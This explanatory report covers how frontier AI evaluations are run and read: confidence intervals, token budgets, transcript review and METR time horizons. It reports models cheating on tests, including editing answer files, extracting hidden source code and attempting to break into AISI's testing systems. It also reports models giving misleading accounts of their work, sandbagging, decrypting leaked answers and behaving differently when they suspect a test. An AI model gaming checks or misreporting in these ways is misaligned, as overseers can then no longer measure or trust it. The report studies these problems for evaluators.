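On AISI's practice network The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. With so few attempts, a 95% interval for the newer version's true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Even if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction could appear about a quarter of the time.

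The interval comes from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is unreliable for small samples. If a model fails all ten attempts, the estimated standard error is zero, so the range runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the familiar 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval, which combines the results with a stated starting assumption.

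Miller recommends the familiar method mainly for large question sets. He calculates that a test would need about 1,000 questions to reliably detect a 3-point difference between two models. Few agentic tests are close to that size, so the advice from Bowyer and colleagues usually suits them better.

A model that fails all ten attempts at a task can still have a considerable chance of success. If its true success rate were 26%, it would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so a tester cannot confidently exclude rates up to about 26%. Whether ten failures are enough to rule out a capability depends on the threshold. A model with a 50% success rate would fail all ten attempts less than 0.1% of the time, so ten failures are strong evidence that a model is below a 50% threshold. Six successes in ten are consistent with a true rate above or below 50%.

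Ten failures are much less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. They do not rule out a true success rate of 5%, and at that rate an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. A tester would need 59 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. If each attempt took as much time and money as GPT-6 Astra's typical attack on AISI's Zero Energy network, 59 attempts would cost about $25,000 and take more than 2,500 hours, although many could run at once. Even 59 failures on one network would be weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

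Testers can learn more from a few runs by combining them with other results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the UK institute that analyses runs, tasks, subject areas and models together. The researchers designed it to work with fewer than 20 results per test. If a model has only a few runs in one area, the method moves its estimate for that area towards its results in similar areas. This adjustment could hide an unusual strength. If a model is very good at one kind of hacking but weak at most others, its estimate for that kind could be too low until testers have enough results.

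AISI also found that, on a set of general agent tasks, models tended to either solve a given task every time or never solve it, much like GPT-5 on METR's tasks. A statistical model that allowed for this pattern fitted the results better than one that did not. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses the same family of statistical models to estimate from a few runs how often an agent would succeed on every one of several attempts, and how much its score would change with different prompts.

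Fixed thresholds also need a rule for uncertain results. Luettgau and colleagues point out that if a policy sets the danger level at 25%, a score of 24.9% should cause almost as much concern as one of 25.1%. A developer could instead promise to act once the probability of being over the threshold reached a stated level. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and the developer has promised stronger safeguards once there is a 10% probability of exceeding it. If all success rates are considered equally likely before testing, six successes in ten attempts imply a 73% probability that the true rate is above 50%, so the developer would have to act. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that people may ignore uncertainty even when they have good statistics, and a rule fixed in advance would help with this too.

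### Larger token budgets

A run also ends if the agent uses up its token budget, so a low score may mean only that the budget was too small. The UK AI Security Institute found that success on its hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling added 5 points, raising a score from 30% to 50% would take four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens.

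Larger token budgets also improve performance on tasks other than hacking. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. On Terminal-Bench, performance was still improving at ten times the budget that public tests typically report.

Recent models benefit the most from larger budgets. According to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of work by AISI and Irregular, older models soon lost track of what they were doing, while those released after November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's harder tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. METR (2026) also gives reasons to think new models improve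 most at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached with any amount of spending. A test with a small budget would therefore understate progress as well as ability.

More tokens do not help indefinitely. The philosopher Toby Ord points to METR's results for GPT-5 and other models, where the length of task each model could complete eventually stopped rising with cost. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found such plateaus among models from every period it examined. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, such as by running code or trying out an attack. On a set of medical questions, every model reached its plateau within the standard budget. Hacking gives an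 agent unusually clear feedback, so a tight budget is more likely to understate its ability at hacking than at research that depends on judgment.

### Choosing and reporting a budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets different token limits for different purposes. To compare models over time, it limits each run to 2.5 million tokens. Without this limit, recent models solve so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a time horizon for them. AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what models can do. On its practice networks, it has allowed up to 100 million tokens and expects that a higher limit would improve the results further.

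A rule-out needs the more generous budget, to give the model a fair chance to pass. One way to set it is to estimate what a plausible attacker would spend. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. At $150 an hour, that work would cost $3,000, so an attacker might reasonably spend that much on an agent instead. Going from $10 to $3,000 a run is a little over eight doublings. At 5 points per doubling, the score would rise by about 40 points if the trend held, which is far too much to leave out of a safety decision.

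Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the computing an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. If every task has the same token limit, and that limit is just enough for a one-hour task, the agent gets about a twentieth of what it needs for a 20-hour task. It might then fail all the long tasks because it ran out of tokens, which would look like a lack of ability.

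Testers can avoid running every task at the largest budget by trying that budget on a sample first. If it produces no new successes, a smaller budget is probably enough for the rest. The UK AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop, which it says continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are stable or precise enough. Testers should choose the stopping rule before they see any results, because stopping as soon as a score looks reassuring would bias the score.

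A useful report gives the success rate at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it was still rising at the largest one. It also states how many runs hit the limit. If 30 of 100 runs failed and 25 of those had run out of tokens, the failures reflect the budget more than the model's ability. A useful report gives costs in tokens as well as dollars, because prices change quickly. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, so an attack that was at first too expensive for a small group could soon have become affordable without any improvement in the model.

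## Checking that a score means what it appears to mean

A multiple-choice answer leaves little to investigate, because the model either picks the right letter or doesn't. An agent may take hundreds of steps to reach a hidden flag, but the scoring program checks only the flag. So an agent that copied the flag from a website gets the same mark as one that broke into the practice network, and an agent whose browser crashed gets the same mark as one that had no idea what to do. To tell these cases apart, testers have to read the transcript, which records the agent's actions, the computer's responses and often the model's written reasoning.

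Nobody can read every transcript closely. Reading the roughly 1,000 runs in one of METR's assessments would take a person 250 hours at 15 minutes each. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) notes that the transcripts of long tasks can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. Testers therefore use software to pick out runs for people to read. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual flags from its staff to choose which runs its reviewers check for cheating.

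### Failures caused by the environment

Besides software crashes, an agent may run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out), exceed a website's limit on requests or get stuck on an awkward button. Such failures make the score too low. Testers can find them by searching failed runs for error messages, timeouts and commands that the agent repeated without effect, then fix the fault and repeat the run.

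This check can also make a score too high. Errors are common in ordinary computer work, and a skilled agent often finds a way around them. If six runs hit the same crash and three recovered, the crash doesn't fully explain why the other three failed. Testers who look for faults only in failed runs will also miss faults that helped a model succeed.

One such fault is unintended internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which a setup error gave Claude models open internet access. Anthropic found three of these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the fourth was in a set that its search for relevant transcripts had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious.

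A broken task can also lead a model to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that an error had made impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the rules, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### Successes that came from cheating

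Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. AISI uses the broader term "cheating" for any shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone.

Tests of AI research are especially vulnerable to gaming because the agent often works on the same computer as the program that scores it. Moukpe and colleagues note that testers on RE-Bench caught agents trying to change the files that held the correct answers or exploiting the way computers round numbers. On their own DeltaML-Bench, they detected gaming in up to 47.9% of runs with the ordinary scaffold and in none with the search scaffold they designed.

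In their audit, one program looks for results typed directly into the code, and another checks that the agent left behind a trained model and plausible training logs. Language models then review the code and the record of the run. Some of these rules could flag honest work, since one looks for words such as "dummy", which programmers use for many innocent purposes. Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often the audit flagged honest work or missed cheating, so the search scaffold's clean result could include undetected cheating.

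AISI used a language model to review hacking runs by five leading models, with 475 runs for each. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates were:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. The cheating rates count attempts, many of which may have failed, so they don't mean that AISI's scores are 8 to 14 points too high. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and it knows of no published result that includes a successful cheat.

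They are minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases. Suppose a model cheats in 60 of 475 runs, and a monitor catches 80% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 48 cheating runs and about 21 honest ones. Human reviewers can clear the honest runs, but they will see none of the other 12 cheating runs unless they also read a sample of the runs the monitor passed. AISI estimated its monitor's miss rate using cheating that people had found. That estimate could be too low, because it leaves out any cheating too subtle for people to notice.

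Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. When AISI did so, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A model's description of its work can also mislead reviewers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice at first took some flagged runs for false alarms because the model's explanations seemed honest. But the explanations gave slightly different numbers from the code, and the differences mattered. Reviewers therefore need to check the code as well as the model's account of it.

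After reviewers confirm that a run involved cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR normally counts it as a failure. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when cheating runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

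Counting cheating as failure may make the score too low, because the model might have solved the task without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR also tried leaving out the runs with cheating, but that removed the data for several long tasks. The estimate became 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to Research & Development World. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

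A cheating run can still be evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that breaks into the computer running a hacking test has failed the task as written, but it has shown hacking skill. Testers should record such a run separately, since a score of zero would hide that skill.

### Answers that the model found or remembered

An agent with internet access may come across the answers to a test, which inflates its score. BrowseComp, for example, tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the test's answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

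Testers can search transcripts for the name of the test, known solution pages, and the answer appearing before the agent should have been able to work it out. They can also block the solution pages and repeat the run. If the model memorised a solution during training, the transcript won't contain a search for it. The agent may go straight to the right file, but an expert who recognised a common flaw might do the same.

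Keeping test tasks private only partly protects against misleading scores. Kapoor and colleagues argue that training tasks increasingly resemble test tasks, so a model can do well on a new private task because it has practised many similar ones. The skill is real and the model hasn't cheated, but the score may exaggerate how well it would handle less familiar work. Agents with internet access also have more solutions to find each year, which distorts comparisons over time.

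### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals lower an agent's score, as they do on question sets, but they are usually easy to find in a transcript. An agent may also agree to a task, then stop at a step it considers harmful. Testers can search for phrases that models use when they decline, read the last few steps of failed runs, and ask the developer for a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Refusals are harder to recognise when the agent does a safer version of the task and reports that it has finished.

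Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is much harder to detect because a deliberate failure can look like any other. By the time of its 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 leading systems and had not detected any model sandbagging spontaneously. Models can sandbag when told to, as Moukpe and colleagues note in describing an earlier experiment with research agents. AISI's finding is moderately reassuring about the models of 2025, but how reassuring depends on how well AISI could have recognised a deliberate failure.

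A model that solves most two-hour tasks but fails many easier tasks of the same kind may be deliberately underperforming, although broken tasks could produce the same pattern. Testers can also check for underperformance by training the model briefly on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. This may not work if the model can resist the training, a possibility that *Exploration Hacking* examines.

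A model's written reasoning might reveal a plan to underperform, but testers may not be able to rely on it for long. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties were weakening in the models AISI tested before release, some faster than the researchers had expected.

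### Signs that the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't show how often this suspicion changed the result, because a model can consider the possibility and still behave as it otherwise would have.

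Anthropic tried to measure something closer to that. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model's belief about being tested was connected to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts and Opus 5.5 in 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic did not report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it got better or worse.

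Experiments that change what the model is told are more informative. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their results on safety tests. Telling them the test's purpose did shift the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. All six models also behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real use, so a model that detects signs of a test doesn't always behave more safely.

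In one environment that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line hinted at what the test measured. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it very tentative.

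These results matter most for tests of behaviour, where the tester wants to know what a model would choose to do when it isn't being tested. They matter less for capability tests, because suspecting a test doesn't give a model skills it lacks. If it breaks into a network without cheating or using leaked answers, it has the ability to do so. Failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a model that suspects a test might hold back, and testers rely on failures to rule out dangerous capabilities.

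A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise its capability score. This suspicion led Opus 4.6 to find the BrowseComp answers, and it may make a model more willing to attack. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. In a capability test, that belief could reduce refusals, so the score would better reflect what the model can do. When the aim is to judge the model's behaviour, they recommend treating the attacks as important evidence of a problem even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

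To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its capability score, testers could tell it in a random half of the runs that it is taking a capability test. With 50 runs in each half and a success rate near 60%, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 20 points, so only a large effect would be clear. The experiment would also be of little use for a model that already suspects a test in nearly every run. Testers would then need tasks that the model can't easily tell from real work.

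### Rescoring twenty runs

Suppose a model succeeds in 9 of 20 runs, and its developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if the success rate reaches 50%. Reviewers find that two of the successes came from cheating and two of the failures from a broken tool. The score depends on how they treat those four runs.

| Treatment of the four runs | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the original results | 9 of 20 | 45% |
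| Remove all four | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Count cheating as failure, remove the broken-tool runs | 7 of 18 | 39% |
| Assume all four would have failed in a fair test | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Assume all four would have succeeded in a fair test | 11 of 20 | 55% |

Removing all four runs hardly changes the score, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But the last two rows fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the developer can't settle the question by choosing a convenient rule for these runs. Removing the doubtful runs also assumes that they resemble the other 16. If the model cheated mainly on the hardest tasks, leaving those runs out would make it look more capable than it is.

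The best remedy is to repair the tool, close the shortcut and repeat the four runs. Testers should keep the new results whatever they are, since repeating runs until they succeed would bias the score. They also need time to do this before the developer decides whether to release the model. AISI warns that pressure on outside testers to work quickly may make such checks difficult.

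## Turning results into a time horizon

After reviewers have checked the runs, METR has a record of one model's passes and failures on a couple of hundred tasks. METR uses this record to estimate the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long a qualified person would take. The percentage of tasks passed would be hard to interpret because it depends on how many easy tasks METR included. Adding fifty one-minute tasks, for example, would raise every model's score without any model getting better.

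METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures tasks by the time experts need to complete them because agents often had the skills and knowledge for single steps but struggled to string many together. Expert time also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The method depends on this link, because if models failed ten-minute tasks as often as ten-hour ones, no task length would mark the change from success to failure.

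### From passes and failures to a length

METR assumes that a model's chance of success, *p*, falls along an S-shaped curve as the human time, *t*, increases. With *t* in minutes, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, log₂(*t*) goes up by one each time the task doubles in length, so every doubling lowers the log odds by *b*. METR finds the *a* and *b* that make a model's passes and failures most probable. A high *a* means the model does well on one-minute tasks, and a high *b* means its success rate drops quickly as tasks get longer.

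Suppose that *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6. When success and failure are equally likely, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so log₂(*t*) = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7 and the model's 50% time horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 1.39, so log₂(*t*) = (4.2 − 1.39) / 0.6 ≈ 4.7 and the 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

The success rate changes gradually on either side of the horizon. This model would have a 65% chance of completing a task of about an hour, 35% for one of about four hours and 15% for one of 16 hours. If *b* were 1 and the 50% horizon stayed at 128 minutes, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would rise to about 49 minutes.

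In principle, the formula gives a horizon for any success rate. In the original example, the 99% horizon would be 38 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

Many of METR's tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one can often do the rest. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get a confidence interval, it repeatedly resamples the families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the horizon varies.

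### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. A tester also can't make a long task by adding up short ones. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task, in METR's sense, is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals another fault and the next step makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

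The horizon also does not measure how much of a job a model could do. A model with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a self-contained task that would take someone new to the project a working day. Someone who already knows the project would finish sooner, and most jobs include work with other people and results that a program cannot score.

The time horizon applies to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, because most of the tasks come from those fields. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A two-hour horizon on its tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do at other work, such as planning a virology experiment.

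### The first two sets of tasks

METR's first set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. On those tasks, the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, bringing the total to 228. Many of the removed or rewritten tasks had confusing instructions or scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on.

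The new set changed most of the horizons, as these examples show.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

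Most of the new figures lie within the old confidence intervals. But the figures for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old figures for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

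The additional long tasks also made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the first set of tasks to 2.3 times with the second.

### When the long tasks ran out

That improvement did not last. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could be fairly sure the model was better than its predecessors, but had little idea by how much.

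The interval is so wide because very few tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. Suppose the 31 tasks of eight hours or more all took 16 hours, they alone determined the horizon, and *b* was 0.6. A model that passed 14 of them would have a horizon of about 13 hours, and one that passed 17 would have a horizon of about 20 hours. A difference of three tasks could easily be due to luck or to what the model was trained on.

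METR also recalculated the horizons without the tasks that anyone can read online, about 15% of the set. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the fall came from removing RE-Bench, a handful of public research problems, so the original estimate depended heavily on a few similar tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. METR believes that the scores are genuine, because Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks and Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation problems.

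On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview had reached that limit.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June were even harder to use, because METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. When METR counted cheating as success, it got a horizon of more than 270 hours. The longest task in the set is under 30 hours, so that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

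In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results on a task set with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, including METR's tests of research judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks leading models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

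These figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, or 2.9 doublings. At the new rate, that would take about ten and a half months, and METR had first measured Opus 4.5 eleven months earlier. The match is only approximate because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Faisal also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so METR raised the ceiling partly by relying on less certain task lengths.

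### Few tasks, and tidy ones

METR considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, larger than any decision about the statistics. A different selection could often have doubled or halved a model's horizon. The published intervals account for the chance of drawing different tasks of the same general kind, but not for how the horizons would change if the tasks were more like ordinary work.

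METR's tasks are unusually tidy because they are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the scoring considered the whole result and not just whether it passed automatic tests. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but these findings give reason to doubt that reading.

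Figures from inside the companies suggest that the difference is large. Naam estimated gaps of 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, which, according to Faisal, correspond to 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes on real work. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work and expects horizons to vary greatly between fields, so gaps this large don't contradict its measurements. But they are a reason not to quote "a week of work" without saying what kind of work it is.

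It is harder to tell whether the rate of improvement carries over to messy work. METR found similar exponential growth at different absolute levels in its follow-up work on other fields, which suggests that performance on messy work could follow the same trend with a lag. Naam disagrees, because OpenAI's figure for its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart would predict. But four months at one company is a short record, and employees may give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement.

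Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for Naam's view. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have focused their training. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

### How much depends on the curve

Strong models occasionally fail very short tasks, although METR's formula implies that they almost never will. The fitting procedure can account for these failures only by making the whole curve flatter. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so failures on easy tasks can lengthen a strong model's horizon.

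As a demonstration, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

METR then tried about ten other ways of relating a model's success rate to task length, including simple averages over tasks of similar length and curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, most of these lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. METR's method therefore probably makes recent models look somewhat better at long tasks, and less reliable on shorter ones, than they are.

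To compare the curves, METR hid one family of tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it from the rest. The original formula predicted best when all models shared one value of the slope *b*. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect until March 2026. The software penalized steep curves, which made the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

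Errors in the human times matter here too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose times were overestimated, which gives the strongest models too much credit. The table shows how each adjustment would affect Opus 4.6. The last two rows apply METR's general figures for recent models.

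| Change to the analysis | Approximate 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a pass | 9 hours |
| Other reasonable curves | as low as 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours |
| No human time longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correction for noisy human times | 8 to 9 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |

All these changes shorten the horizon, so 12 hours is probably somewhat high. But ErnestScribbler's adjustment for people who failed a task lengthens it by a similar amount, and every figure in the table except the lowest correction for noise lies inside the interval METR had already published. METR reasonably concludes that better long tasks would help more than a better curve. Some models kept a horizon above eight hours even when METR capped task times at eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated times can't explain the long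 horizons.

### Whether equal ratios are equal gains

The chart's vertical axis gives every doubling the same height, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises are comparable. They replaced log₂(*t*) in METR's formula with a flexible curve, constrained so that longer tasks never became easier, and fitted it to results from 26 models on the 228 tasks.

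The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for models than shorter ones. A slight improvement could therefore move a model from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one, while the same proportional increase at longer lengths would require a much larger improvement.

Their version predicted results on hidden families of tasks better than METR's shared-slope formula on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the finding hardly affects Opus 4.6 or its successors.

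Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The flat region still affects how fast progress appears on the chart, because part of the apparent rise after GPT-4 required little gain in ability. It could also affect the estimated doubling time since 2023, whose data start with some of the models whose horizons changed most.

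They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the tasks in the 228-task set, which all take less than 30 hours. If tasks of 40 to 200 hours were about equally hard for models, a small improvement could move the horizon from a week to a month. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon might stall while models continued to improve. Testers can check for both by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and comparing it with the human time, which they could do for METR's November set.

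In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to any claim that AI ability is growing exponentially. Such a claim requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI provides such a scale, since each measures something related to ability and may give a distorted picture of it.

He is right that METR's data cannot establish that models are becoming "exponentially more capable". But METR can measure tasks in hours of human work without a scale that divides ability into equal steps, so it can still report that the length of task a model completes half the time doubles every few months. A developer setting a threshold in hours doesn't need such a scale either, because it only needs to know roughly where the danger begins and how soon a model might get there.

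### How soon the next length arrives

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the date at which models reach a given length, but not the doubling time. If all horizons were too long by a factor of 2.3, the largest general error that ErnestScribbler considered, models would be 1.2 doublings behind where they appear to be, or a little over four months at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months, if models improve as fast at real work as at METR's tasks. If he is right that they improve more slowly at real work, the delay is longer and keeps growing.

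The doubling time depends much more on the period a forecaster chooses than on the human times. On the 228-task set, METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, a horizon would grow about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold in a year. The 89-day estimate is based on the fewest models, so it is the easiest for one or two unusual results to distort.

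Cotra faced this choice when she made forecasts in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress seemed faster, so she raised her central forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. November's figure of about a working week was close to the top of her range, though it came from a different set of tasks.

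METR also tested whether growth is exponential. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. METR could not usefully fit a curve that eventually levels off, because its early part looks exponential and reveals almost nothing about where it will level off. The good fit is therefore evidence of exponential growth over the past six years, but only weak evidence that growth will continue.

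If the trend does continue, forecasts soon depend heavily on the rate chosen. A working month is about 167 hours, just over two doublings from a 40-hour week. Models would go from a week to a month in about seven and a half months at November's rate, and in more than 14 months at the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported.

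## Reaching a verdict when a model passes the tests

When a model no longer reliably fails any available task, its developer can't use the tests to rule out a dangerous ability, but still has to decide whether to release the model and how closely to guard it. The developer can look for other kinds of evidence, or assume the model has reached the capability threshold and apply the safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic needed to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the ceiling of most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

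### A survey of 16 people

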